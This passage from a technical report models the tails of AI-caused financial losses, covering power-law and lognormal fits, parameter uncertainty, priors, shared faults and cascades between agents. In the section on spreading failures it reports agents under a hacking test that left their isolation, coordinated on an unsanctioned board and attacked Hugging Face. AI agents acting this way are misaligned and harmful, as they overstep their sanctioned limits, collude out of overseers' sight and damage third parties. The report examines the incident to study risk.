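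|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold fixed at 10 deaths | 2.7×10⁻⁵ | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold estimated | 3.5×10⁻⁵ | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 1.6×10⁻⁵ | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Lognormal | 0.9×10⁻⁵ | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The power law had α = 1.4 ± 0.1, and likelihood-ratio tests could not distinguish it from either of the other two families. Under all three, the attack was not a statistical outlier. They agree this well because the tail held over a thousand attacks and the attack in question was less than six times the size of the largest one left in the data. Forecasting a $10 billion loss from a record that ends at $100 million requires extrapolating by a factor of 100 from far fewer losses.

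Estimating the threshold widened the interval considerably. In 15% of the bootstrap samples, the best threshold was 4 or 5 deaths, and in those samples α averaged 1.21 instead of 1.40.

Splitting the attacks by type changed the estimated chance more than switching families did. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate tail for each type of weapon, the overall chance rose to 56%, with an interval from 34% to 84%. International attacks made up 12% of the record, but they had α = 0.93 and on their own gave a 48% chance. A mixture should behave this way, because its heaviest-tailed component accounts for most of the probability far out in the tail.

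Clauset and Woodard tested their method on simulated data and found that its estimates were off by only a few percent, on average, with 100 or more events. But they drew those data from a power law, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when the data come from another family. They also chose not to average the three models, because an average can hide the disagreement between them and make the interval look too precise. So anyone who publishes a pooled forecast should also publish the forecasts that went into it.

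Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on the number of attacks. At about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of another attack of that size was 19% under the lognormal and 46% under the power law. At 400 a year the range was 4% to 12%, and at 10,000 a year it was 64% to 94%. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objected to predicting rare events from history alone. The objection applies most strongly to the number of attacks, which rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

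### Operational losses at banks

Operational losses come from causes such as fraud, system failures and lawsuits. They resemble losses from AI more closely than wars do. Banks hold capital against them, so the choice of tail directly affects how much capital a bank holds. The usual measure is the 99.9% value at risk, the amount that a year's losses should exceed only once in a thousand years.

The tail model almost entirely determines the 99.9% figure. *Keep It Real* shows that, when single losses are heavy-tailed, the distribution of small losses adds only small corrections, which depend on its mean and variance. The paper also found that power laws and lognormals fitted the large losses of big institutions about equally well. So the fit to the data often doesn't show which tail model to use, even though that choice affects capital the most.

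In *A Tale of Tails*, Dutta and Perry compared commonly used models with their own new techniques on loss data from seven institutions that had each reported at least a thousand losses. They concluded that different models for the same institution can give materially different capital estimates. They also warned that some techniques, including extreme value theory, may not be suitable for operational risk, as *Boston Fed assess op risk models* reported at the time. A thousand losses is a large record for AI, but if the tail is the largest tenth, only a hundred of them can be used to estimate the exponent.

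In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan found more consistent results. Their estimates were similar across six large international banks and agreed with the capital that banks had publicly reported. Agreement between banks shows that the losses have regularities, but it can't show that the extrapolation to one year in a thousand is right, since nobody has a thousand years of loss data. *Bank capital for operational risk* describes the models as fragile because small changes in the data have dramatic effects on the output.

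The three-model example shows how large these effects can be. With 20 events a year, the largest loss of the year exceeds the following amounts with probability 0.1%:

| Model | Amount exceeded in one year out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Mixture of half-Gaussians | $0.32 billion |
| Lognormal | $3.1 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1 | $20 billion |
| Pareto, α = 1.4 above $10 million | $2.3 billion |
| Pareto, α = 0.6 above $10 million | $3.2 trillion |

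The first three rows differ by a factor of about 60, although the models agree at $10 million and $100 million. The last two rows, which use the ends of the 95% interval for the exponent from 25 losses, differ by a factor of about 1,400. Even if an insurer with so few losses settled on the power law, uncertainty about the exponent would still leave the required capital almost undetermined.

### Fitting the body and the tail together

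The methods above discard every loss below the threshold. Newer models use the whole record, with a lognormal for ordinary losses and a Pareto-type tail for large ones.

The simplest of these joins the two at a threshold. Bee and Santi (2025), in *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models*, describe a version from 2007 in which the density must be continuous and have no kink. This requires

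μ = ln x_min − ασ²

The lognormal and Pareto parts meet where their densities have the same local exponent. The lognormal in the three-model example would join a Pareto with α = 1 at about $76 million. The probability of a loss above $1 billion would then be 0.0012, compared with 0.00037 under the lognormal alone. But only 1.6% of events would fall in the Pareto part, so a record of 1,000 losses would contain about 16 that provide direct evidence about its exponent.

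A drawback of the condition is that it ties α to the parameters of the body, so thousands of small losses can influence the tail's exponent even if a different mechanism produces the large ones.

Two other models avoid a sharp join. A dynamic mixture from 2002 gives the tail component more weight as losses grow, which removes the threshold but makes the likelihood hard to compute. A more recent model, designed mainly for cyber losses, connects the lognormal to the tail with an exponential segment and finds the threshold automatically.

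Bee and Santi propose a plain mixture with constant weights:

f(x) = p · lognormal(x) + (1 − p) · generalized Pareto(x)

Both components start at zero, so the model needs no threshold. The expectation-maximization algorithm estimates the model by calculating the probability that each loss came from the lognormal, then using these probabilities as weights to re-estimate p and the parameters of each component. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the paper's experiments and on car insurance claims, the mixture fitted about as well as the 2007 and 2002 models and was easier to estimate.

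It still fails on small samples. Bee and Santi simulated data in which 10% of losses came from a generalized Pareto with ξ = 0.5 (α = 2). The median estimate of ξ was about 0.41 with 500 losses, but about −1.06 with 100 losses, around ten of which came from the tail component. At least half of the 100-loss samples therefore gave a negative estimate of ξ, which means the fitted tail had an upper limit, although the true tail was a power law. Bee and Santi suggest that the algorithm sometimes fails to converge in samples this small.

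Analysts also can't use these models to tell the families apart. An analyst who fits one with a positive ξ has already assumed a power-law tail, and would still need to compare it with a model with a lognormal tail. That comparison depends on the same few large losses.

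## What parameter uncertainty does to the ranking

The rankings so far assume known parameters, but an analyst with 25 large losses has to estimate α, μ and σ. The usual approach is a plug-in forecast, which treats the best estimates as exact. A predictive distribution averages the forecast over plausible parameter values, giving more weight to those that fit the losses better. According to *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025), research on extreme risks has concentrated more on estimating quantities such as very high quantiles than on this kind of prediction. Far out in the tail, the two forecasts can differ by orders of magnitude, and using the predictive one can change which family has the heavier tail.

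### Why averaging over α raises the forecast

Under a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the probability that a loss exceeds r times the threshold is r^(−α). This probability is a convex function of α because its second derivative, (ln r)² r^(−α), is positive for r > 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the probability over uncertain values of α is at least as large as the probability at the average α.

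Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4. The probability of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold is 0.016 if α is 0.6 and 0.00006 if α is 1.4, so the average is 0.008. Almost all of this average comes from the case α = 0.6, and it is eight times the probability of 0.001 at the mean value, α = 1.

*Comparison Between Bayesian and Frequentist Tail Probability Estimates* (Shen, González and Pericchi, 2019) uses convexity to explain why Bayesian forecasts of extreme events usually exceed plug-in ones. Its general proof shows that the tail probability at the average parameter and the tail probability at the best estimate approach each other as the loss grows. But both go to zero, and so does the margin that convexity provides, so the proof doesn't establish which forecast is larger. For the Pareto, a simpler argument shows that the Bayesian forecast is larger for large enough losses. If α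 has some positive probability p of being at most a, where a is below the estimate α̂, the Bayesian forecast is at least p·r^(−a), so its ratio to the plug-in forecast r^(−α̂) grows without limit as r increases.

Nearer the threshold, whether uncertainty raises or lowers the forecast can depend on which parameter the analyst averages. As a function of ξ = 1/α, the probability is convex only when ln r is greater than 2ξ, which for ξ = 1 means losses above 7.4 times the threshold. For smaller losses, uncertainty about ξ around a fixed mean can lower the forecast.

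### The predictive tail of a Pareto

The average requires a prior, a set of weights the analyst assigns to the possible values of α before seeing any losses. The usual reference prior, meant to add as little information as possible, is proportional to 1/α, so it gives the range from 0.5 to 1 the same weight as the range from 1 to 2.

Let T = Σ ln(x_i/x_min), so that α̂ = n/T. The likelihood of n losses is proportional to α^n e^(−αT). Multiplying it by the prior gives a gamma distribution for α with shape n and rate T, whose mean is α̂. The predictive survival function is then

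S(x) = E[(x/x_min)^(−α)] = (1 + ln(x/x_min)/T)^(−n)

This is the earlier calculation for an exponential loss with a gamma-distributed rate, applied to the logarithm of the loss. With α̂ = 1 it gives:

| Multiple of the threshold | Plug-in | Predictive, 25 losses | Predictive, 5 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0022 | 0.013 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1.7×10⁻⁵ | 0.0013 |
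| 1 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8×10⁻⁷ | 0.00028 |

*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) finds a similar pattern in economic losses and deaths from climate extremes. Its predictive analysis agrees with ordinary extrapolation at intermediate levels but leads to different conclusions at extreme ones.

The local exponent of the predictive tail is n/(T + ln(x/x_min)). With 25 losses and α̂ = 1, it falls from 1 at the threshold to 0.78 at 1,000 times the threshold and 0.64 at a million times. It keeps falling towards zero, because small values of α account for more and more of the average as the loss grows. The predictive tail is therefore heavier than any power law, falling only as a power of ln x, like the log-Pareto.

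The mean of such a distribution is infinite for any number of losses and any estimate of α. With 25 losses and α̂ = 3, the plug-in mean is 1.5 times the threshold, but the predictive mean is infinite. The predictive mean diverges because of losses beyond about 17 million times the threshold, where the local exponent drops below 1. The economist Martin Weitzman based his "dismal theorem" about catastrophic risk on this kind of divergence.

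The predictive probabilities can also be interpreted as frequencies, without a prior. Suppose many analysts each draw 25 losses from a Pareto with the same true α and use the plug-in forecast to calculate the level that the next loss has a 0.1% chance of exceeding. The next loss will exceed that level in 0.22% of cases, whatever the true α is. With five losses each, it will do so in 1.3% of cases. An insurer that sets reserves at the plug-in level will therefore exhaust them more than twice as often as planned if it estimates α from 25 losses, and 13 times as often if it uses five.

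*The predictive discrepancy* (Sweeting and Jewson, 2026) studies priors that give correct frequencies in this sense. For a model with a single location parameter, which shifts the whole distribution, a flat prior on that parameter is exact. Taking the logarithm of ln(x/x_min) turns the Pareto into such a model, with location −ln α. A flat prior on ln α is the prior 1/α, so the prior 1/α is exact for the Pareto. Most models have no prior that is exact at every level, and in those models the relative error in the exceedance probability normally grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

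Errors in α also affect many future losses at once. With 25 losses and α̂ = 1, the predictive probability that the next two losses both exceed 1,000 times the threshold is (1 + 2 ln 1,000/25)^(−25), or 1.7×10⁻⁵. Squaring the probability for one loss gives only 5×10⁻⁶. An insurer can't diversify this error away by writing more policies, because every policy relies on the same estimate.

### The Gaussian and the lognormal

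A Gaussian needs a prior for both the mean and the standard deviation. The standard choice is flat in the mean and proportional to 1/σ, which Sweeting and Jewson's theory again identifies as exact. The uncertain precision then has a gamma distribution, which turns a Gaussian into a Student-t, as in the section on mixtures. If the n observations have mean m and sample standard deviation s, then

S(x) = Pr(t > (x − m)/(s√(1 + 1/n)))

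where t has a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The Gaussian's predictive tail is thus a power law with α = n − 1. With 25 observations, the probability of exceeding the mean by six standard deviations rises from 10⁻⁹ to about 2×10⁻⁶. With five, the predictive tail has α = 4, which is heavier than that of a Pareto known to have α = 5.

For a lognormal, the same formula applies to ln x, so the loss has a log-t distribution. For large x, the survival function of the loss falls like (ln x)^(−(n−1)). The mean is therefore infinite here as well, although every lognormal with known parameters has a finite mean. Log-t distributions already have practical uses, and *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) cites a study that used one with five degrees of freedom to predict how much medical studies differ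 from one another.

### When the lognormal has the heavier tail

The tail of the predictive Pareto falls like (ln x)^(−n), and that of the predictive lognormal like (ln x)^(−(n−1)). The ratio of the lognormal tail to the Pareto tail therefore grows in proportion to ln x, so the lognormal has the heavier tail. When the parameters are known, the Pareto always has the heavier tail, whatever their values.

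The ranking reverses because the lognormal has two unknown parameters and the Pareto has one, so the lognormal loses one more degree of freedom. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) states that if the Pareto's threshold is also unknown, the standard prior is proportional to 1/(α x_min). With that prior, the predictive Pareto tail also falls like (ln x)^(−(n−1)), so neither tail is heavier by the limit test.

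The order also depends on how much data each model uses. If an analyst fits the lognormal to all 250 events and the Pareto to the 25 above a threshold, the lognormal's tail falls like (ln x)^(−249) and the Pareto's like (ln x)^(−25), so the lognormal again has the thinner tail, as in the textbook order. If the analyst instead fits the lognormal only above the threshold, the average over its parameters doesn't exist under the standard prior, because the weights of the many lognormals that imitate a Pareto there add up to infinity.

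The three-model example shows when the reversal matters. Suppose the estimates are the same as before, α̂ = 1 for a Pareto above $1 million and μ = −0.522 and σ = 2.204 for the lognormal, but each model's estimates come from only a few losses:

| Loss exceeded | Losses behind each model | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Parameters known | 0.001 | 0.00037 |
| $1 billion | 25 | 0.0022 | 0.0015 |
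| $1 billion | 5 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| $1 trillion | Parameters known | 10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻¹¹ |
| $1 trillion | 25 | 1.7×10⁻⁵ | 7×10⁻⁷ |
| $1 trillion | 5 | 0.0013 | 0.0020 |

With five losses, the lognormal gives the higher probability at both sizes. With 25, the Pareto still gives the higher probability, and the lognormal overtakes it only at a loss whose dollar value has tens of billions of digits. More usefully, parameter uncertainty with 25 losses brings the two probabilities much closer together. At $1 trillion, the Pareto's probability is over 25,000 times the lognormal's when the parameters are known, but about 25 times when the forecasts include parameter uncertainty.

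### Parameter error against the choice of family

With 25 losses above $1 million and an estimated α of 1, the interval for α runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. The next table compares two ratios for the three-model example. The first is the Pareto probability at α = 0.6 divided by the Pareto probability at α = 1.4. The second is the Pareto probability at α = 1 divided by the lognormal probability.

| Loss exceeded | Ratio between the ends of the interval for α | Ratio between Pareto and lognormal |
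|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 250 | 2.7 |
| $10 billion | 1,600 | 20 |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 420 |
| $1 trillion | 63,000 | 26,000 |
| $10 trillion | 400,000 | 4.6 million |

For losses up to about $2 trillion, roughly two million times the threshold, uncertainty in α affects the forecast more than the choice of distribution family does. An analyst forecasting a $10 billion loss would therefore gain more from a better estimate of α than from knowing whether to use the Pareto or the lognormal.

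The changeover point depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. If the 25 losses all exceed $10 million, and both models give the same probability of exceeding that amount, the changeover comes at about $400 billion. The table also measures the interval from end to end, which makes the effect of parameter error look larger. Measuring only from α = 1 to α = 1.4 puts the changeover at about $25 billion.

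Parameter uncertainty still matters after choosing the lognormal. With 25 events and μ held fixed, the 95% interval for σ runs from about 1.7 to 3.1. The probability of a loss above $1 billion is about 1,000 times higher at the top of that interval than at the bottom.

Shevchenko (2008), in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*, shows what this does to a bank's capital. He simulated ten lognormal losses a year with μ = 1 and σ = 2, and estimated the annual total that a bank should exceed once in 1,000 years. The true value is about 4,900. In one simulated history, the estimates were:

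| Years of data | Losses | Plug-in | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 800 | 2,100 |
| 15 | 150 | 3,600 | 5,000 |
| 40 | 391 | 3,700 | 4,100 |
| 400 | 4,003 | 4,900 | 4,900 |

After five years, the predictive estimate is more than twice the plug-in estimate. It is still less than half the true value because this history happened to begin with small losses. Averaging over parameters gives the right frequency across many histories, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative record. Across 100 simulated histories, the predictive estimate after 40 years still exceeded the plug-in estimate by an average of about 10% of the true value.

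Averaging over a family's parameters can't correct for choosing the wrong family. *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021) fitted a lognormal to data from a shifted Pareto with α = 4, 3 or 2. Standard Bayesian prediction limits performed poorly for all three values, and worst for α = 2. A forecaster therefore has to average over families as well as over the parameters within each one.

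### How the tail depends on the prior

The far tail of a predictive distribution comes from parameter values that fit the data very poorly: α near zero for the Pareto and very large σ for the lognormal. The posterior weight of these values depends largely on the prior.

| Family | Prior | Far tail of the predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Proportional to 1/α | Falls like (ln x)^(−n) |
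| Pareto | Flat in α | Falls like (ln x)^(−(n+1)) |
| Pareto | No α below b | Power law with exponent b |
| Lognormal | Proportional to 1/σ | Falls like (ln x)^(−(n−1)) |
| Lognormal | Flat in σ² | Falls like (ln x)^(−(n−3)) |
| Lognormal | Half-Gaussian in σ, with scale τ | Power law with exponent near 1/τ |
| Lognormal | No σ above a maximum | Close to a lognormal with that σ |

Either distribution can therefore have the heavier tail, depending on which bounds and priors the analyst chooses. The lognormal's tail is heavier with a lower bound on α and the prior 1/σ. The Pareto's is heavier with an upper bound on σ and the prior 1/α.

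In the Pareto rows, changing the prior from 1/α to flat lowers the forecast probability of a loss above 1,000 times the threshold. With 25 losses, it falls only slightly, from 0.0022 to 0.0018, but with five losses it falls from 0.013 to 0.0055. The 1/α prior is preferable because its forecasts give the correct frequencies. If analysts with five losses use the flat prior, the next loss exceeds the level to which they assign a 0.1% chance of exceedance in about 0.3% of cases.

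A lower bound on α restores a power law because the smallest allowed exponent eventually dominates the average, though sometimes only at very large losses. With 25 losses, α̂ = 1 and a bound of 0.5, the local exponent without the bound would fall to 0.5 at about 70 billion times the threshold, and the bound has little effect much below that. With five losses and the same α̂ and bound, the exponent would fall to 0.5 at about 150 times the threshold, so the bound affects forecasts that matter.

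Shevchenko and *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (2009) both recommend allowing only α above 1 if a bank wants to rule out an infinite expected loss. This restriction isn't enough, because the mean for a given α is α x_min/(α − 1), and its average over α is still infinite if the density of α is positive right down to 1, as it is for the gamma distributions they use. A finite mean needs a bound strictly above 1, or a density that vanishes quickly enough near 1. The restriction also has a large effect on the probabilities. With 25 losses and α̂ = 1, it lowers the forecast at 1,000 times the threshold from 0.0022 to about 0.0004, which is less than the plug-in forecast. An analyst should impose it only with evidence that α exceeds 1, and not just to get a finite answer.

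Priors for σ need the same care. Analysts often use a Gaussian truncated at zero for parameters of this kind, according to *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (2022). If the prior is the positive half of a Gaussian with scale τ, then for large losses the averaged density contains the factor exp(−(ln x)²/2σ² − σ²/2τ²). This factor is largest at σ² = τ ln x, where it equals x^(−1/τ), so the predictive tail is a power law with an exponent near 1/τ. An analyst who sets τ = 2 to make the prior vague gets a tail exponent of about 0.5 and an infinite mean, probably without noticing.

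*Bayesian Method of Moments (BMOM) Analysis of Mean and Regression Models* uses no prior. It uses the maximum-entropy distribution of σ², which is the least informative one given certain averages. The prediction then follows a Laplace distribution instead of a Student-t. Applied to the logarithms of losses, this method also gives a power law. If the standard deviation of the predicted logarithm is 2.2, the exponent is √2/2.2, or about 0.64.

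### Uncertain exponents and errors about errors

Taleb has two lines of work on how uncertainty thickens tails. *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (Taleb, 2016) proves that spreading α around a fixed mean raises the expected loss if every possible α exceeds 1. This is again due to convexity, this time of α/(α − 1).

In one of his examples, α − 1 is lognormal. If α averages 1.5 and the standard deviation of ln(α − 1) is 1, the expected loss is 6.4 times x_min, compared with 3 times x_min when α is exactly 1.5. In another, α − 1 has a gamma distribution, and the expected loss is finite only if the standard deviation of α is smaller than its mean minus 1. With the same mean of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the expected loss to about 4.1 times x_min, and a standard deviation of 0.5 makes it infinite.

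Taleb applies this to historical violence. He argues that unreliable records of past wars make α uncertain, so the true expected toll is more likely to be above the estimate than below it. The theorem supports that conclusion only if errors in the records leave the average α unchanged. If chroniclers exaggerated the largest death tolls, the estimated α is too low, and correcting it would lower the expected toll, possibly by more than convexity raises it.

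The second line of work concerns errors in the error estimates. In *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012), Taleb complains that quantitative fields rarely put the errors in a model's assumptions back into the model, and give no reason for stopping where they do. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, turn this into a calculation, starting with a Gaussian whose standard deviation σ may be too high or too low by a fraction ε, with equal probability. A second error of the same kind applies to the first, and so on. After n layers there are 2^n equally likely scenarios, and the variance is σ²(1 + ε²)^n.

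Parameter uncertainty makes extreme values much more likely. With five layers of uncertainty and ε = 0.1, values above 3σ become 2.7 times as likely and values above 5σ become 146 times as likely. With 25 layers and the same ε, values above 10σ become about 3.6×10¹⁸ times as likely. The paper attributes this last figure to an error of 1% (ε = 0.01), but the captions of its two tables are swapped. The factor for ε = 0.01 is about 3,300.

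Contrary to another claim by Taleb and Cirillo, the tail doesn't tend towards a power law as layers accumulate. Any finite number of layers gives a finite mixture of Gaussians, whose tail is still Gaussian. With 25 layers and ε = 0.1, the widest component has a standard deviation of 10.8σ and a weight of about 3×10⁻⁸. Adding layers without limit doesn't produce a power law either. The logarithm of the scale falls by about ε²/2 per layer on average, so the scale shrinks towards zero in almost every scenario, while a few scenarios with enormous scales drive up the variance. As layers are added, the probability of exceeding any fixed value eventually falls.

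Their other derivation of a power law models the precision, 1/σ², as a product of many small errors, which gives it a lognormal distribution. The resulting integral has no closed form, so they replace the lognormal with a gamma distribution that has the same ratio of standard deviation to mean, and get a Student-t distribution. They call the gamma a lower bound on the risk because its right tail is lighter than the lognormal's. But large losses come from precisions near zero, where the gamma has far more probability than the lognormal.

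Replacing the lognormal precision with a gamma one therefore creates the power law. If the logarithm of the precision has a standard deviation of 0.7, the gamma gives a Student-t with about 3.2 degrees of freedom and an infinite fourth moment. With the lognormal, every moment is finite and the tail is close to a lognormal's.

The effect is milder when the errors shrink from layer to layer. Taleb and Cirillo take a first error of 20% and make each later error 90% of the one before. The variance then rises by only 23%, and the fourth moment rises to about 3.3 times its original value. The scale cannot exceed about 6.7σ, so beyond that range the tail again falls as fast as a Gaussian's.

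These objections concern the limiting shape and don't weaken the case for including known errors. Taleb and Cirillo accept that analysts must stop adding layers somewhere, but ask them to state that the stopping point is a subjective choice. Measurement error is a layer that analysts often omit. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (2026) added it to a model of earthquake magnitudes and found that ignoring it understated both the risk of future earthquakes and the uncertainty about that risk. Dollar figures for AI losses, many of which come from claims in lawsuits or press reports, are likely to contain larger errors than seismograph readings.

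## What the causes and records of AI losses say about their tail

When an analyst has data on only a few large losses, the forecast depends heavily on the prior for α or σ. Knowing how AI failures cause losses could help the analyst choose that prior, as could records of past incidents. But the causes could produce several different tails, depending on details that nobody has measured, and the records contain very few dollar amounts.

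### Multiplied effects and interrupted growth

The loss from a faulty AI answer is the number of people who receive it, times the share who act on it, times the average harm to each. When a loss is a product of k factors, its logarithm is a sum:

ln X = ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln F_k

If the factors are independent and none dominates, the central limit theorem makes this sum roughly Gaussian and the loss roughly lognormal. The variances of the logarithms add up to σ². Three factors that each typically vary 3.6-fold in either direction are enough to give σ = 2.2, the value in the three-model example.

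This argument describes ordinary losses better than extreme ones, because the central limit theorem is most accurate near the middle of a distribution. The far tail depends on the tails of the individual factors. If the number of users has a power-law tail and the other factors have light tails, then by Breiman's lemma the loss has a power-law tail with the same exponent.

Other harms keep growing until someone stops them, such as malware that spreads or an agent that goes on making bad trades. Suppose the loss starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate g, and that the operator has a constant chance δ per day of stopping it. The time T until it stops is then exponential, and

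S(x) = Pr(T > ln(x/x₀)/g) = (x/x₀)^(−δ/g)

This is a Pareto distribution with α = δ/g. If the loss doubles every three days and operators take ten days on average to stop it, α is 0.43. If they take three days, α is 1.44 and the expected loss is finite. Random variation in the growth makes the tail somewhat heavier. With volatility s, α is the positive root of s²α²/2 + gα = δ. In the ten-day case, a daily volatility of 0.3 lowers α from 0.43 to 0.40.

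If randomly growing losses all stopped after the same length of time, they would be lognormal. Mitzenmacher's history of the two distributions covers both mechanisms. What separates them is how the chance of stopping the loss changes as time passes. With steady growth:

| Chance per day of stopping the loss | Tail of the loss |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the time elapsed | Falls like a lognormal's |
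| Constant | Power law with α = δ/g |
| Falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed | Log-Pareto |

Large losses are usually easier to notice, which favours the first row. The third row may apply when an attacker hides well, because a breach that has gone unnoticed for a year is probably one that defenders are bad at finding. Data on how long AI incidents last before someone contains them would help to choose a family of distributions. Such data may also be easier to collect than dollar losses, since small incidents have durations too.

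### One fault shared by many users

In both mechanisms, each loss is a separate event with its own causes. But many AI systems rely on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could reach a large share of users at once.

Suppose a faulty update affects 100,000 businesses, and each loses $100,000 on average. If their individual losses are independent and exponential, the total is $10 billion with a standard deviation of only $32 million. The distribution of losses then has a narrow lump at $10 billion in addition to its ordinary tail. The next table adds such a lump to the Pareto and the lognormal from the three-model example, with one event in a thousand being a shared fault:

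| Loss exceeded | Pareto | Lognormal | Pareto with lump | Lognormal with lump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 0.00037 | 0.0020 | 0.0014 |
| $5 billion | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| $20 billion | 0.00005 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00005 | 10⁻⁶ |

At $5 billion, the Pareto's probability is about ten times the lognormal's without the lump, but only 1.2 times with it. For losses of that size, how often shared faults happen therefore matters more than which family fits ordinary losses. Above $10 billion, the lump adds nothing, so the choice of family matters as much as it does without the lump.

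A real lump would be wider, because providers differ in size and some faults do far more harm than others. If the harm per customer is uncertain but the same for everyone, the total harm is that amount times the number of customers. The total then has the same shape of tail as the harm per customer, however many customers there are.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about shared faults. Suppose a common shock happens with probability q, and the mean claim per customer is μ₁ if it happens and μ₀ if it doesn't. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)² instead of zero. An insurer whose assets per customer are below μ₁ by some fixed margin becomes insolvent with a probability of at least about q, however many policies it sells.

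Their example is a shock that has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $50,000 for each of 10 million customers. They put the expected cost at $5 billion. The expected cost is a poor guide to this kind of loss, because the shock hits either everyone or no one and costs $500 billion when it happens.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion for a fleet of agents built on one model. The fleet's expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, has a floor that remains however large the fleet grows. They call their numerical parameters illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem, so their work supports the existence of a lump but doesn't estimate its size or frequency.

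### Failures that spread between agents

A fault can also spread from one agent to the next instead of reaching every system at once. Suppose each failing agent causes a Poisson-distributed number of others to fail, with mean R. If R is exactly 1, the total number of agents that fail has a power-law tail with α = 0.5. If R is below 1, the tail follows this power law only up to a certain size, then declines exponentially. The change occurs at around 190 agents when R = 0.9 and around 20,000 when R = 0.99.

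When R is above 1, the distribution again has a lump at large outbreaks. In a large fleet with random contacts and R = 2, a single failure has about an 80% chance of starting an outbreak that reaches about 80% of the agents. Otherwise, it spreads to only a few agents before dying out. A small change in how strongly agents influence each other can therefore change the shape of the distribution.

An attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gives some evidence that agents influence each other. OpenAI agents broke into the platform in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. If the agents had acted independently, each with a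 1% chance of attacking, about 12 would have joined, and almost certainly fewer than 35.

The attack shows that an analyst can't safely treat failures by copies of one model as independent. It can't be used to estimate R or the exponent of a loss distribution, because it is a single event and the agents also shared a task and had the same reasons to attack. Nagaraj and Lee's model allows for both routes. Agents that defer to one another increase the total harm, and failures can spread between agents through persuasion even after operators cut their technical connections.

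### Crossing a critical threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, derives a tail from a sudden change in a system's behaviour. The system has a control parameter, written a here because α already denotes the tail exponent, which might measure computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks on the system. The system stays in a safe state and causes no loss until a exceeds a critical value a_c, when it jumps to a different state x and causes a loss proportional to |x|^p. Random variation sometimes pushes the parameter above a_c, and Perrier concludes that the loss has an "asymptotically Pareto-like" tail.

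The proof allows x to be proportional to either (a − a_c)^(−m) or (a − a_c)^m above the threshold, where m is positive, and these lead to different tails.

Under the first, the loss diverges as a approaches a_c from above. Write it as y = C(a − a_c)^(−mp). The loss exceeds y only when a lies in a narrow window just above a_c, of width (C/y)^(1/(mp)). If a has a positive, continuous density f at a_c, then for large y

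S(y) ≈ f(a_c) · (C/y)^(1/(mp))

This is a power law with α = 1/(mp), whatever tail a has. For m = 1/2 and p = 2, α is 1. Keeping the system away from the threshold most of the time lowers the density f(a_c), and so lowers the probability of every large loss by the same factor, but leaves α unchanged. The exponent α rises only if the density vanishes at a_c. If it vanishes like (a − a_c)^k, α = (k + 1)/(mp).

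This derivation of a power law is valid, but its premise is hard to match to a real system. Losses are largest when *a* has barely crossed the threshold, and they shrink as *a* rises further. If *a* measures autonomy or computing power, one would expect losses to grow as *a* rises.

Under the second behaviour, the loss grows with a, as y = C(a − a_c)^(mp). A loss above y now requires a to exceed a_c + (y/C)^(1/(mp)), so the loss inherits its tail from a:

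| Distribution of a, far out | Tail of the loss |
|---|---|
| Has an upper limit | Has an upper limit |
| Gaussian | Falls roughly like exp(−c·y^(2/(mp))) |
| Exponential | Falls like exp(−c·y^(1/(mp))) |
| Lognormal | Close to a lognormal, with σ multiplied by mp |
| Power law with exponent κ | Power law with exponent κ/(mp) |

Only the last row gives a Pareto-like tail, and it assumes that *a* already has one. The conclusion therefore also requires assuming either that the loss diverges at the threshold and *a* has positive density there, or that the loss grows and *a* is itself a power law.

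Perrier's proof combines the two cases. According to the theorem, the loss exceeds y exactly when a is at least a_c + η(y), and η(y) goes to zero as y grows. If both were true, the probability of exceeding y would approach the probability of crossing the threshold instead of zero, and infinite losses would have a positive probability. In the diverging case, η(y) does go to zero, but the large losses come from values of a below a_c + η(y). Later in the proof, the solution for η(y) grows with y, which is the second case. The working example also belongs to the second case, because its stable state, √(a/3), starts at zero when a crosses the threshold at zero.

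Perrier makes a smaller error in equating the shape parameter ξ of the generalized Pareto distribution with 1/(mp). In the diverging case, α is 1/(mp) and ξ is 1/α, so ξ is mp. If mp = 2, a reader who took ξ to be 0.5 would use α = 2 instead of the correct α = 0.5.

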